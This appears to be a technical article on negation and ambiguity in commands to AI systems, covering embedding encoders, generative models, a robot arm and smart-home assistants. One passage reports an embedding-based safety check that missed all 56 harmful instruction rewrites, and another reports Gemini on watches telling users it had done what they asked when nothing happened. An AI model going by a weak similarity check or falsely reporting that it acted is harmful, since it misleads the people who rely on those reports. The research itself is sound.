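Zhang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with contrastive training, which pulls some pairs of embeddings together and pushes others apart. They started with about 250,000 unlabelled utterances from public dialogue collections. For each utterance, a language model with 40 billion parameters inferred the customer's intent and then generated "hard" examples. A hard positive expresses the same intent in different words, while a hard negative looks related but has a different intent or rejects the original one. The researchers also searched the collected utterances for more positives and negatives.

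For each utterance u, the training increases this ratio, where s is cosine similarity:

exp(s(u, p)/γ) / Σ exp(s(u, nⱼ)/γ)

The sum covers all the negatives in a small batch of examples, and γ, the temperature, controls how much a small difference in similarity changes the ratio. With γ at 0.1 and one negative, if the positive has a similarity of 0.75 and the negative 0.92, the ratio is e^(7.5 − 9.2), or about 0.18. If training changes the similarities to 0.85 and 0.70, the ratio rises to about 4.5. A second ratio swaps u and p.

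The best version of Instructor-large went from 23.4% to 51.1% on triplets with direct requests, and from 3.3% to 20.4% on those with indirect requests. (The 3.3% differs slightly from the 3.6% above because these results cover only half of the data. The researchers used the other half to choose the best version.) This is a big improvement, but the encoder still does only about as well as a coin toss on direct requests, and far worse on indirect ones.

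The gains also depended on the mix of training examples. The results below are from the half of the data that the researchers used for selection. The middle two columns are from a test in which the encoder should match an utterance to the name of its intent rather than the name of the negated intent.

| Training examples | Direct request nearer than negation | Plain requests recognised as plain | Negations recognised as negated | Ordinary intent classification |
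|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 22.5% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 86.1% |
| All kinds of generated example | 36.9% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 86.5% |
| No generated negatives | 16.7% | 58.9% | 89.7% | 87.5% |
| No generated positives | 56.7% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mix | 53.3% | 93.9% | 82.3% | 87.8% |

When trained on all kinds of generated examples, the encoder got better at recognising negations, but it also mistook about a quarter of plain requests for negated ones. In a home, that would mean ignoring a person who says "make it warmer". One prompt caused most of these errors. The researchers used it to generate things the customer would not want, then treated the answers as positives in training. For a reminder to pick up Charlie, one such positive was "i'd rather avoid forgetting to pick up charlie". These examples probably taught the encoder that a sentence about not wanting something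 can match a plain request. Removing this prompt alone brought recognition of plain requests back up to 93.1%.

Without generated positives, the encoder did best on the triplets but lost about three points on ordinary classification. Across all the versions Zhang and colleagues trained, triplet and negation scores tended to fall as classification and clustering scores rose. The best mix mostly avoids this conflict, but a developer who retrains an encoder on negations should still check that it handles plain commands as well as before.

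### Negation in general-purpose embeddings

The encoders in the toolkit date from 2023 or earlier. Newer general-purpose models train on much larger and more varied collections of text. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight of them, which have 109 million to 560 million parameters.

Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and used a rule-based tool to negate the first sentence in each pair. One pair was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which the raters considered almost equivalent. One encoder gave this pair a similarity of 0.82, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.94.

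That example is worse than average. Among the pairs that people rated most similar, the encoders put the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of cases. In the next group, which people considered roughly equivalent, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time.

Most of the difference between this 77% and the 23% in the toolkit must come from the tests rather than from better encoders, because two older encoders that Cao also tested scored 71% and 74%. Cao's best-rated pairs are close paraphrases that often share many words, while requests from two people who want the same thing from an assistant may have hardly any words in common.

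A harder test in the same study combines negation with antonyms. The encoder must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates. For "the room is warm", the candidates might be "the room is not cold", "the room is not warm" and "the room is cold", and the first would count as correct. Zuanazzi and colleagues found that people don't treat "not cold" as quite the same as "warm", but it is clearly the best of the three. The two older encoders scored 33%, the same as guessing, and the eight newer ones averaged 59%. An encoder built from a language model with 7 billion parameters reached 82%, but another of about the same size got only 59%, so size alone doesn't guarantee a high score.

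Cao's remedy leaves the encoder unchanged and adjusts how much each number in the embedding counts. A program uses examples of a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation to find which numbers help tell the paraphrase from the negation, then gives those numbers larger weights. With 200 training examples, the average score of the eight newer encoders on the harder test rose from 59% to 74%.

A small invented example shows how this can work:

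- "make it warmer": (3, 3, 1)
- "turn up the heating": (1, 4, 1)
- "don't make it warmer": (3, 3, −1)

With equal weights, "make it warmer" has a similarity of 0.87 with "turn up the heating" and 0.89 with "don't make it warmer", so the negation is closer. Doubling the third number in each vector changes the similarities to 0.88 and 0.64. The third number already distinguished the negation from the requests, but it was too small to change which command was closer.

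Re-weighting raised the newer encoders' average accuracy on simple negations from 77% to 82%, but their similarity scores then agreed slightly less well with human ratings in general. Cao suggests using the new weights only for tasks where negation matters. Weights learned from simple negations also didn't transfer very well to the harder test, where they improved results by only about two points.

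### How much is due to shared words

An encoder could fail most of these tests because it gives too much weight to shared words, even if it represents negation quite well. A negation made by editing a sentence keeps nearly all of the original's words, while a paraphrase may have almost none of them.

Jaccard overlap is a common measure of shared words. It divides the number of words two sentences have in common by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Make it warmer" and "don't make it warmer" share three of four distinct words, so their overlap is 0.75. "Make it warmer" and "turn up the heating" share no words, so their overlap is 0.

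Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested the objection by varying wording and meaning independently. Each of 20 instructions had versions that kept its meaning and versions that reversed or broke it. Half of each kind used wording close to the original, and half used very different wording. Frias measured how often an encoder gave a higher similarity to a version that kept the meaning than to one that didn't. Random guessing would give 50%.

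When the reversals had similar wording and the faithful versions had different wording, as in most earlier tests, all nine encoder set-ups scored 4% or lower, and many scored zero. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that were equally close to the original wording, the two strongest encoders got 79% to 90% right, while others scored near chance. The test has only ten pairs in each category, so these percentages are rough, but the difference between 4% and 80% is too large for the small sample to explain.

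Besides testing whether u is closer to p than to n, Zhang and colleagues used the toolkit to test whether p is closer to u than to n. For example, "turn up the heating" should be closer to "make it warmer" than to "don't make it warmer", and neither has an advantage in shared words. The request without the negation was closer in 84% to 88% of triplets with direct requests and in about 70% of those with indirect requests. So the encoders that do so badly on the main test do move a sentence's vector in a sensible direction when the sentence is negated, but not very far.

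This makes the encoders look better, but the error still occurs in practice because users do negate commands by adding a word or two, and developers do store the plain command as an example. Frias audited a safety check in use that was meant to detect when rewriting an instruction had changed its meaning. The check compared embeddings and raised an alarm if the similarity fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 harmful changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a similarity of 0.96.

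No better cut-off was available, because the check gave faithful rewrites similar scores. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives another small example. Adding "very well" to a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while adding a negation gave 0.98. A threshold high enough to reject the negated sentence would also reject the harmless change.

Frias also tried adjusting the cut-off for word overlap. This got 75% right on the project's own collection of rewrites, but only 53%, little better than guessing, on a collection written in a separate session. People vary too much in how they reword things for a simple correction to work.

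### From close vectors to a wrong intent

Whether close vectors lead to a wrong action depends on how the system uses them. A nearest-intent system that stores only plain commands is most at risk. It is almost certain to match "don't make it warmer" to "make it warmer", because no stored example is closer, and so turn up the heat. Adding negated examples under a "no change" intent gives the system a correct intent to match. It may still pick the wrong one if the user says "don't turn up the radiator" and the store contains "turn up the radiator" but no negated version of it.

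In the toolkit's test that compares an utterance with two intent names, one of them negated, the encoders matched negated utterances to the negated name in about 78% to 82% of cases. This accuracy is much higher than the triplet results suggest, but the encoders still matched about one in five negated utterances to the wrong name. (Zhang and colleagues also give 87.4% for Instructor-large on the full data, but that doesn't fit their figures of about 79% for each half.)

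The test may also be easier than it looks. Many of the negated names contain words such as "no" or "not", so an encoder can succeed partly by matching one negation word to another. One of the errors was on "i like this song, don't skip it", whose correct name, "stay at current song", has no negation word to match. The toolkit also doesn't test negated utterances in ordinary classification with dozens of intents, so it doesn't directly show how often they would trigger the wrong action.

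A trained classifier can do better than a distance measure because it can give some numbers more weight than others. In the invented example above, a classifier that used only the third number would always tell "make it warmer" and "don't make it warmer" apart, even though their similarity is 0.89.

There is good evidence that embeddings can be used to tell antonyms from synonyms. In Luisto's study, a small neural network did this with 85% accuracy using embeddings from OpenAI's larger model, even though no word appeared in both the training and the test data. A simpler classifier, which could only add up weighted numbers, scored 52%, but that may be due more to the set-up than to the embeddings. Luisto subtracted one word's vector from the other's, and the result changes sign when the two words swap places, which a weighted sum can't handle.

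Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found something similar inside generative models. Cosine similarity barely separated antonyms from synonyms, but a simple classifier trained on the models' internal numbers identified antonyms with up to 68% accuracy in a model with 70 million parameters and up to 98% in one with 8 billion. Guessing among the five possible relations would give 20%. These models read both words together, though, which makes the task easier than judging a single command.

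Models that match text to pictures can also represent a difference that their similarity scores barely show. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that searching for "a" thing and searching for "no" such thing ranked pictures in almost the same order. The text embeddings did contain a fairly consistent change for "not", but it had too little influence on the score. The researchers then used the model only to estimate how likely the thing was to be present, and had ordinary software subtract that estimate from 1. This method ranked a picture without the thing above one with it 89% of the time, compared with 11% for the score from the full phrase. *Converse* divides the work in a similar way.

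Simple corrections to the embedding itself are less dependable. In *The Sound of Absence*, Kuan and Lee (2026) studied models that match text to sounds. These models give "a sound of cat meowing" and "no cat meowing sound" similar embeddings. Subtracting a fraction of the unwanted sound's embedding helped the models choose between a few descriptions but made little difference when they had to search a whole collection.

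A trained classifier is therefore a safer choice for a home assistant than a bare similarity score, provided that its training data includes the distinctions it has to make. The data can easily cover "warmer" and "cooler", since people often ask for both and each has its own label or slot value. "Don't make it warmer" is harder to cover. If every training command is a plain request, the third number in the invented example never helps to predict the right label, so nothing in training leads the classifier to give it any weight.

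## How generative models process "not"

Suppose a generative model reads "don't make it warmer" and writes a call that raises the temperature by 2 degrees. Either the "don't" had no effect inside the model, or something else outweighed its effect. In the first case, developers have to teach the model what "don't" does. In the second, they only need to strengthen the effect it already has.

Early tests suggested that "not" had little effect. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) had models complete sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ..." and measured how much weight their top predictions gave to wrong answers such as "painkiller". Larger models had worse error scores. In one family, the smallest model (125 million parameters) did best. GPT-J (6 billion) scored 0.083, and GPT-3 (175 billion) scored 0.172. This is probably because larger models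 memorise more of their training text, where "ibuprofen" and "painkiller" often occur together.

Errors also rose sharply when the researchers put the plain sentence just before the negated one, because the models tended to repeat the plain sentence. This is worrying for home assistants, since "don't make it warmer" may well come right after someone else says "make it warmer".

### The "not" registers but often loses

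A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model missed the "not". To find out, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, compared pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair has two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog". A generative model scores every possible next word, and it passes if the correct candidate scores higher than the other.

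The researchers ran 648 pairs through six models of about 7 billion parameters. These were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The models got 92% to 97% of the plain prompts right, but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. One wrong completion was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird."

The second measure, sensitivity, is the share of pairs in which "not" moves the scores in the right direction, even if the wrong answer still wins. Some invented scores show the difference:

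| Prompt | Score for "frog" | Score for "dog" | Lead of "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... is indeed an amphibian ..." | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| "... is not an amphibian ..." | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The model gets the second prompt wrong because "frog" still has the higher score. But its lead has shrunk from 6 to 1, so the pair counts as sensitive. In all six models, the scores moved in the right direction in over 95% of pairs. This test is easy to pass, since even a tiny shift counts, but the average shift was larger than for randomly chosen pairs of words. The "not" nearly always has an effect, but about half the time the effect is too small to change the answer.

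An accuracy of about 50% could also mean that the models were guessing. Zhou and colleagues argue that the models were instead biased towards the familiar answer. They tested saved versions of one model, OLMo 2, from different stages of its training. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early on, then rose and levelled off, whereas a guessing model would have stayed near 50%.

### Two ways to compute "not gas"

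A generative model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and groups of artificial neurons then process the result at each position. The vector at the last position determines the scores for the next word.

There are two main ideas about how a model could use this machinery to handle negation. In suppression, it raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. In construction, it builds a vector that represents "not an amphibian", which raises the scores of words that fit, such as "dog".

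Zhou and colleagues found signs of both in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). By the fourth layer, a simple classifier could use the vector at "amphibian" to detect almost perfectly whether "not" came before it. Around layer 14 of Llama, attention heads passed information to the last position that favoured fitting words, such as "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Disabling the attention heads around that layer sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts.

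The researchers concluded that construction plays the larger part. According to another language model, the words that the middle layers promoted most included at least one that fitted the negated phrase in over 80% of examples. The words that those layers suppressed most included one related to the negated concept in just over 30%. This comparison probably overstates the role of construction somewhat, since more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". The drop in accuracy is firmer evidence that these layers matter, though it doesn't show which of the two methods they use.

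Construction suits quiz questions better than commands. Changing "not gas" to "solid" gives a good answer, but changing "not warmer" to "cooler" would turn a prohibition into a command to do the opposite. The study didn't test whether this happens when a model writes device calls.

### Heads that bring back the familiar answer

If the middle layers handle "not" correctly, something later must override their output. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention heads in the middle-to-late layers, around layer 17 in Llama. These heads raise the score of "frog" because it is associated with "amphibian", even when "not" comes between them. Linking "warmer" to "raise temperature" is the same kind of shortcut.

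To test the explanation, the researchers disabled all the attention heads from a chosen layer onwards. The last position could then draw only on itself and on a meaningless marker at the start of the text. Accuracy on negated prompts improved in every model:

| Model | Normal | Late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
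| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

Accuracy on plain prompts stayed close to normal. The gains on negated prompts are probably slightly overstated, because the table shows each model's best starting layer, which the researchers found using the same prompts. Even with these gains, about a third of the answers were wrong, so the late heads can't be the whole explanation.

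### Newer models repeat themselves too

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, all trained to follow instructions. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to factual questions, logic problems and questions about pictures. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" They then checked whether the model's answer changed, using only questions it had answered correctly without the negation.

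| Model | Parameters | Answer changed | Answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not public | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not public | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 62.6% | 37.4% |

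The Llama and OLMo models can't process pictures, so their averages cover only the text questions. When a model did change its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, although the strength of this pattern varied. The reverse would be better, since a model that is confident about Madrid should be able to identify it as the answer to rule out. Models also tended to give the same answers to different negated questions. A model that tends to answer Paris will do well on the question about Spain and badly on the same question about France.

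To see how this comes about, Yoon and colleagues looked inside several of the models, mainly the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. When the model successfully changed its answer, three things happened:

- Attention heads that help retrieve "Madrid" drew less on the word "Spain".
- Other heads drew more on "the capital of", which kept the answer a city.
- Certain neurons raised the score of a favourite city, such as Paris.

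The model weakens one answer and strengthens another without using "Madrid" to work out which city to exclude. It fails if this shift is too small or if the answer it favours happens to be the one it should avoid.

The same changes occurred in failures, but more weakly. In successful cases, one important attention head cut the share of its attention on words like "Spain" from 36% to 9%. When the model repeated itself, the share fell only from 38% to 17%. When the researchers artificially strengthened the changes in 606 failures, the model still repeated its answer in 58% of them.

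The link with confidence is harder to explain. If confident answers persist despite "not" because the model retrieves them more strongly, the heads that retrieve them should give them more support when the model fails. Yoon and colleagues found no such increase in any of the four models they checked.

### Where the two explanations differ

Both studies found that "not" affects the model internally, but they explain the failures differently. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to a separate shortcut that overrides a mostly sound computation. Yoon and colleagues think the computation itself is often too weak and doesn't adjust to what it should exclude.

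The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. "An animal that is not an amphibian" includes the group to exclude, and the model can build a representation of everything else. "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't mention Madrid, so the model has to retrieve the answer before it can avoid it. Training may also matter, since Zhou and colleagues studied base models, while the other models had further training.

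The two explanations are compatible, and neither accounts for all the errors. Disabling the late heads left many answers wrong, and so did strengthening the correction. "Don't make it warmer" is closer to the amphibian prompt because it names the action it forbids, so the explanation based on late shortcuts may be more relevant to commands, although neither study tested commands.

### Training a stronger correction

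Yoon and colleagues propose a training method that exaggerates the effect "not" already has. It compares the model's scores for the first word of the answer with and without the negation, and then sets new target scores:

target = plain score + β × (negated score − plain score)

When β is 1, the target is the score the model already gives after "not". The method picks the smallest β, from 1 upwards, at which another answer outscores the original answer by as much as the original led on the plain question.

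Suppose "Madrid" scores 12 and "Paris" 8 on the plain question, and 11 and 9 on the negated one. Adding "not" cut the lead of "Madrid" from 4 to 2. With β at 4, the target scores are 12 − 4 = 8 for "Madrid" and 8 + 4 = 12 for "Paris", so "Paris" now leads by 4. If "Madrid" had started at 10, with a lead of 2, a β of 2 would be enough to swap the two scores. Confident answers therefore get a stronger correction. A second part of the training penalises any change to the model's answers to plain questions.

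The researchers trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on one set of factual questions. On new questions from that set, the share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97%. On the other five sets, it rose from 47% to 85%. The model's general ability barely declined.

Simpler methods had side effects. Penalising the original answer made the model change it nearly every time, but almost half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. When trained on examples of acceptable alternatives, the model gave answers of the right kind, but it gave the same one to about 92% of the questions in a typical category.

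The proposed method does less for questions where the original answer is also the model's favourite. Changed answers there rose only from 34% to 40%. (The figure for the remaining questions is 67%, which doesn't fit the overall rates of 85% and 97%, so these two numbers may not be reliable.)

### What has changed since 2023

The finding that larger models handle negation worse no longer holds in general. In the table above, Gemma 3 improves steadily from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Size is still a poor guide across model families, because the 4-billion-parameter Gemma did better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

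Even the older evidence was mixed. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) lists results from 2022 for models trained to answer questions about passages containing negation. Accuracy rose from 58% with 220 million parameters to 73% with 3 billion. Truong and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions could matter more than making it larger. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, with "not" added, GPT-3 scored 53% and its instruction-trained version 77%. But that version did slightly worse than GPT-3 at completing sentences like the one about ibuprofen. The researchers also warned that newer models might behave differently, since ChatGPT had done well on a few hard examples.

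Targeted training helps small models too. Rezaei and Blanco trained BERT-large, an encoder with 336 million parameters, to judge whether one sentence could follow another after a program had added or removed a "not". This raised its accuracy on the passages from 48.5% to 51.9%, a useful gain that does not solve the problem.

Newer models can still be very sensitive to how a question expresses negation. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models what follows from statements containing words such as "probably" and "might". Switching between "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it not correct that ...?" changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. Part of this effect reflects ordinary English usage, since the second wording often invites a "yes" in conversation. Many models also favoured one answer, "yes"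 or "no", whatever the question, even when it contained no negation.

Step-by-step reasoning might help, but these studies provide little evidence on this. Zhou and colleagues scored only the next word, so the models could not reason first. Yoon and colleagues don't state whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned before answering. Neither study included the strongest models available by the end of 2026. A model that first writes "the user wants no increase" is more likely to get the call right. But reasoning takes time, and an assistant built for speed may skip it on a short command like "don't make it warmer".

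### From quiz questions to commands

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and someone who heard it might assume the speaker had misspoken and answer "Madrid" anyway. But "Don't make it warmer" is an ordinary request with a fairly clear meaning. Developers therefore can't use the error rates from these quizzes to estimate how often an assistant will turn up the heat by mistake.

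The right response also differs, because the quiz requires another answer of the same kind, while a prohibition usually requires no action. A model that applied the quiz habit to prohibitions might respond to "don't turn on the kitchen light" by turning on the bedroom light.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested negated commands directly, using a robot arm. The arm's control model takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It had learned only from demonstrations with plain instructions. In five household tasks, it succeeded in 229 of 250 trials with plain instructions but only 31 of 250 with negated ones. After retraining, it succeeded in 227 and 222. These are the results for each negated instruction, out of 50 trials:

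| Instruction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl in the microwave, except the steel one | 0 | 48 |
| Put everything in the cabinet except the diamond | 1 | 50 |
| Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks | 4 | 47 |
| Put meat and vegetables on plates without mixing them | 9 | 40 |
| Hand over some tableware, but not the knife | 17 | 37 |

If the model had ignored everything after "microwave", it would probably have picked the ceramic bowl about half the time. The zero for the steel bowl suggests that naming that bowl drew the arm to it. A program that picks out "bedroom" from "all the lights except the bedroom" makes the same mistake.

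### How the robot learned exceptions

The training method, NegaAlign, needs no new demonstrations. For each task, the researchers write a negated instruction, a plain one that satisfies it, and a plain one that violates it. For the microwave, the two plain instructions are to put in the ceramic bowl and to put in the steel bowl.

The original model processes the same camera image with each of the two plain instructions. The program compares the results to find the parts of the image where changing the instruction makes the most difference, which mostly show the relevant objects. It then trains small added layers so that, with the negated instruction, the model represents those parts as it does with the instruction to use the ceramic bowl. The rest of the model stays fixed.

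Training targets the model's representation of the image because the instruction affects the arm's movements mainly through that representation. When Li and colleagues stopped the text from influencing it, the movements no longer depended on which object the instruction named. Blocking the direct route from the text to the movements made little difference.

Each added layer also has a gate, which learns to stay almost closed for plain instructions and to open for negated ones. In simulation, a version without the gate still followed negated instructions well, but its success rate on plain ones fell from 93% to 41%. That would make it a poor choice for a home assistant, since most commands contain no negation.

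The researchers also tried a simpler approach in simulation. A separate model with 2 billion parameters rewrote each instruction before the robot received it. The success rate on negated instructions was 56%, compared with 88% for NegaAlign. The rewriting model sometimes dropped the exception, turning "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate". It also changed plain instructions that needed no rewriting, and the success rate on those fell from 93% to 72%.

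A robot could score well on the negated instructions by avoiding any object they name. To rule this out, the researchers also asked it to do what those instructions had forbidden. After training, the robot put the steel bowl in the microwave in 23 of 25 trials and handed over the knife in 21 of 25. Across all five tasks, it did as asked in 109 of 125 trials, compared with 114 before training. So it had learned to treat "the steel bowl" and "except the steel bowl" differently.

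But the robot may have learned this only for particular sentences. The real-world test used the same five negated instructions as the training, so the results don't show what the robot would do with a new exception. This matters because a household can't list every exception in advance.

All five instructions also leave the robot something to do. One of the simulated tasks trains it to treat "pick up the bread but do not place it on the table" as a request to put the bread on a plate. The method therefore looks more promising for "turn off all the lights except the bedroom" than for a prohibition like "don't make it warmer".

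## Ambiguous commands: which device, which direction, how much

A system that handles negation correctly can still misread an ambiguous command. To carry out "Make it warmer," it has to work out which device the user means, which way to move that device's setting, and how far.

"Warmer" is ambiguous because it has more than one distinct meaning. It can describe the temperature of a room or the colour of its lamps, since people call yellowish light warm and bluish light cool. The command is also underspecified, because it leaves out slots the action needs, such as the room and the amount. And it is vague, because it sets no sharp boundary between enough and too little. A rise of 0.1°C makes the room warmer, but hardly anyone would be satisfied with it, and few people could name the exact rise they want.

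These problems need different solutions. A system can resolve the ambiguity by asking "The heating or the lights?" and fill a missing slot by asking "Which room?" Asking "How many degrees?" is less useful, because the user may not have a number in mind. It is easier to change the temperature by one degree and let the user ask for more. With vague amounts, the most important thing is to be consistent. A "smidge" of volume can be 5% or 10%, as long as it is the same each time. In the release notes for its home products, Google (2026) promised more predictable responses to requests such as "make the living room a little warmer", and suggested "turn it up a smidge" for the volume.

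Commands can be underspecified to different degrees. *Sasha* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts with "turn on the kitchen light at 8am", which gives the action, the device and the time. "Lighten up the kitchen in the morning" only hints at them, and "help me wake up" specifies none of them. Neither does "make it cozy in here", which could involve the heating, the lamps, the music or several of these.

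King and colleagues built a prototype to see what language models do with such commands. Its prompt contained the command and a description of the home's rooms and devices, and the model chose devices and wrote new settings for them. Twenty people judged the results, giving 600 labels. The models could be inventive, but the researchers also found seven common types of failure. Their improved assistant, Sasha, works through a request in several steps. It was less likely than the prototype to act when it should have done nothing, and it changed fewer unrelated devices. Seven people also tried Sasha in a test home.

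The prototype's prompt required the model to choose settings if any device was relevant to the command, and to report failure if none was. In a home with a thermostat and colour-changing lamps, both are relevant to "make it warmer". The model couldn't ask which one the user meant, so it had to guess or change both.

### Warmer light has a lower number

A system that correctly concludes that "make it warmer" refers to a lamp can still make the light cooler by raising its colour temperature. Manufacturers use this measure, given in kelvin (K), to describe the colour of white light. It is the temperature at which an ideal glowing object would give off light of that colour. Light at 2,700 K is yellowish, like that of an old-fashioned bulb, and light at 6,500 K is bluish white, like daylight, so making the light warmer means lowering its colour temperature.

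If a lamp is set to 4,000 K and the system changes it in steps of 500 K, "make it warmer" should lower it to 3,500 K. But a system that records the direction as "up" may raise it to 4,500 K, which makes the light bluer. If the user repeats the command, the lamp goes to 5,000 K. The system has identified the intent and the device correctly, and in a sense the direction too, since "warmer" means "up" on a thermostat.

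Some lamps make this more confusing by using another unit, the mired, which is 1,000,000 divided by the colour temperature in kelvin. On that scale, warmer light has a higher number:

| Setting | Before | After "make it warmer" | Direction of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, °C | 20 | 21 | up |
| Lamp, kelvin | 4,000 | 3,500 | down |
| Lamp, mireds | 250 | 286 | up |

A safer design records the effect the user wants, such as "warmer", and leaves software written for that device to convert it to a number. A developer can then check each conversion separately. If a language model writes the number itself, the developer has to trust the model to get the direction right every time.

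Users can also give the number themselves. Kellen (2026), in *Google Home Gets Big Voice Update With Several Improvements*, reprints Google's August announcement that its assistant could set lights to an exact colour temperature, such as "a warm 2700 kelvins". ChannelNews' *Google’s Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users* (2026) also describes 2,700 K as a setting for a warmer atmosphere. An exact number makes the direction clear, but it only helps people who know the scale. Someone who assumes that more kelvin means more warmth might ask for 5,000 and get a bluish light, even though the system did exactly what they said.

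### "Turn the air conditioning down"

"Turn the air conditioning down" can mean less cooling, just as turning down music or a gas ring means less sound or heat. It can also mean more cooling, because the number on the display is usually a temperature, and lowering it increases the cooling.

As a simple model, suppose an air conditioner works harder the further the room is above the target temperature:

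cooling demand = room temperature − target temperature

With the room at 26°C and the target at 24°C, the demand is 2. A change of one degree then gives these results:

| What the user means | New target | Cooling demand |
|---|---|---|
| Less cooling | 25°C | 1 |
| A lower temperature | 23°C | 3 |

A user who wanted less cooling but gets a lower temperature setting ends up with three times the intended demand. Heating doesn't have this problem, because its demand is the target minus the room temperature. In a room at 18°C, lowering the target from 21°C to 20°C also reduces the heating. A developer who tests "turn it down" only on radiators will never see the error. Many air conditioners also have a fan speed setting, which the user may mean instead, particularly if the complaint is about noise.

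Good evidence on how English speakers divide between these readings is hard to find. In Google's thermostat schema, "turn down a little" seems to mean a lower temperature, but the schema covers heating as well as cooling and isn't evidence of what users mean.

People disagree about some similar phrases. If a Wednesday meeting "has moved forward two days", some English speakers expect it on Monday and others on Friday. Google suggests that users try "Move my workout back an hour", which could likewise move a six o'clock workout to five or to seven.

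As with the lamp, a system can interpret "less cooling" correctly and still reverse the action when it writes the device call. If it stores the request as "down" and puts −1 in a message such as Amazon's AdjustTargetTemperature, the target drops to 23°C and the cooling increases.

### How Gemini for Home chooses a device

Google plans to finish switching from Assistant to Gemini for Home in the summer of 2027, according to *Google Home is sorting out issues with speakers, cameras, lights, and more* (Schenck, 2026). During 2026, the company made several changes to how Gemini chooses a device when a command doesn't clearly identify one.

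"Turn off the kitchen" names a room, so the system has to decide what in the room to turn off. Google says the command has affected only the lights since March. This is probably what most people mean, and it avoids the worst mistakes. If the fridge is on a smart plug, turning off everything in the kitchen could spoil the food. But someone who also meant the coffee machine may leave the house with it still on.

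The same update changed which devices belong to a group. Devices that the user hasn't assigned to a room no longer respond to general room requests, and "turn off all lights" applies only to the current home. In an example from Google, the system now uses the manufacturer's data to recognise "Table Glow" as a lamp, so "turn on the lights" includes it even though its name doesn't contain "light". King and colleagues' prototype relied on names to work out what a device was for, so an unusual name could have misled it.

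Fixed rules like these are fast and predictable, but they can't help when a home has two bedroom lamps and the user says "turn on the bedroom lamp". In November, Google let Gemini ask a follow-up question instead of guessing when several devices match (Keverenge, 2026, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*).

This is evidence of what Google intended, but not of how often the changes work. The company also writes its release notes with Gemini's help and warns that the notes may need correcting.

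### Reports of the wrong device

Users have described many cases of an assistant acting on the wrong device. In Android Authority's *Google Home is becoming a house of glitches, users say* (2025), one user asked the assistant to turn off a fan, and it turned off all the lights instead. Another asked it to turn off the bedroom lights, and it turned off every light in and around the house. These complaints are from July 2025, before Gemini for Home arrived, so they concern the older Assistant. Users made similar complaints after the change. In TechRadar's *Should you upgrade to Gemini for Home?*, one says that even when given a very specific instruction, Gemini "seems to just do whatever it wants instead". Other people in the same discussions had no trouble.

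Nobody can calculate an error rate from such reports, because they don't show how many commands worked. People whose lights work normally have little reason to post about it. An Android Authority reader poll on whether Google's speakers still worked as expected drew 10,311 votes, but the voters were people who had opened an article about glitches.

The reports don't establish a cause either. When "turn off the fan" turns off the lights, the speech recogniser may have missed the word "fan", the system may have picked the wrong intent, or someone may have registered a ceiling fan with a built-in lamp as a light. To find out, an engineer would need the transcript, the chosen intent and the device call.

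Two faults in the autumn of 2026 could easily have been blamed on the wrong part of the system. In the first, some users couldn't change the colour of their lights by voice. *Google Home can once again change smart light colors for you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the colour selector in Google's app and automatic routines failed too, so the fault was probably somewhere after the command had been understood, not in understanding colour words. In the second, Gemini on smartwatches told users that it had carried out their commands when nothing had happened. *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the assistant could still control devices from phones and speakers, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the fault was in the connection between the watch and the home.

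### When to act and when to ask

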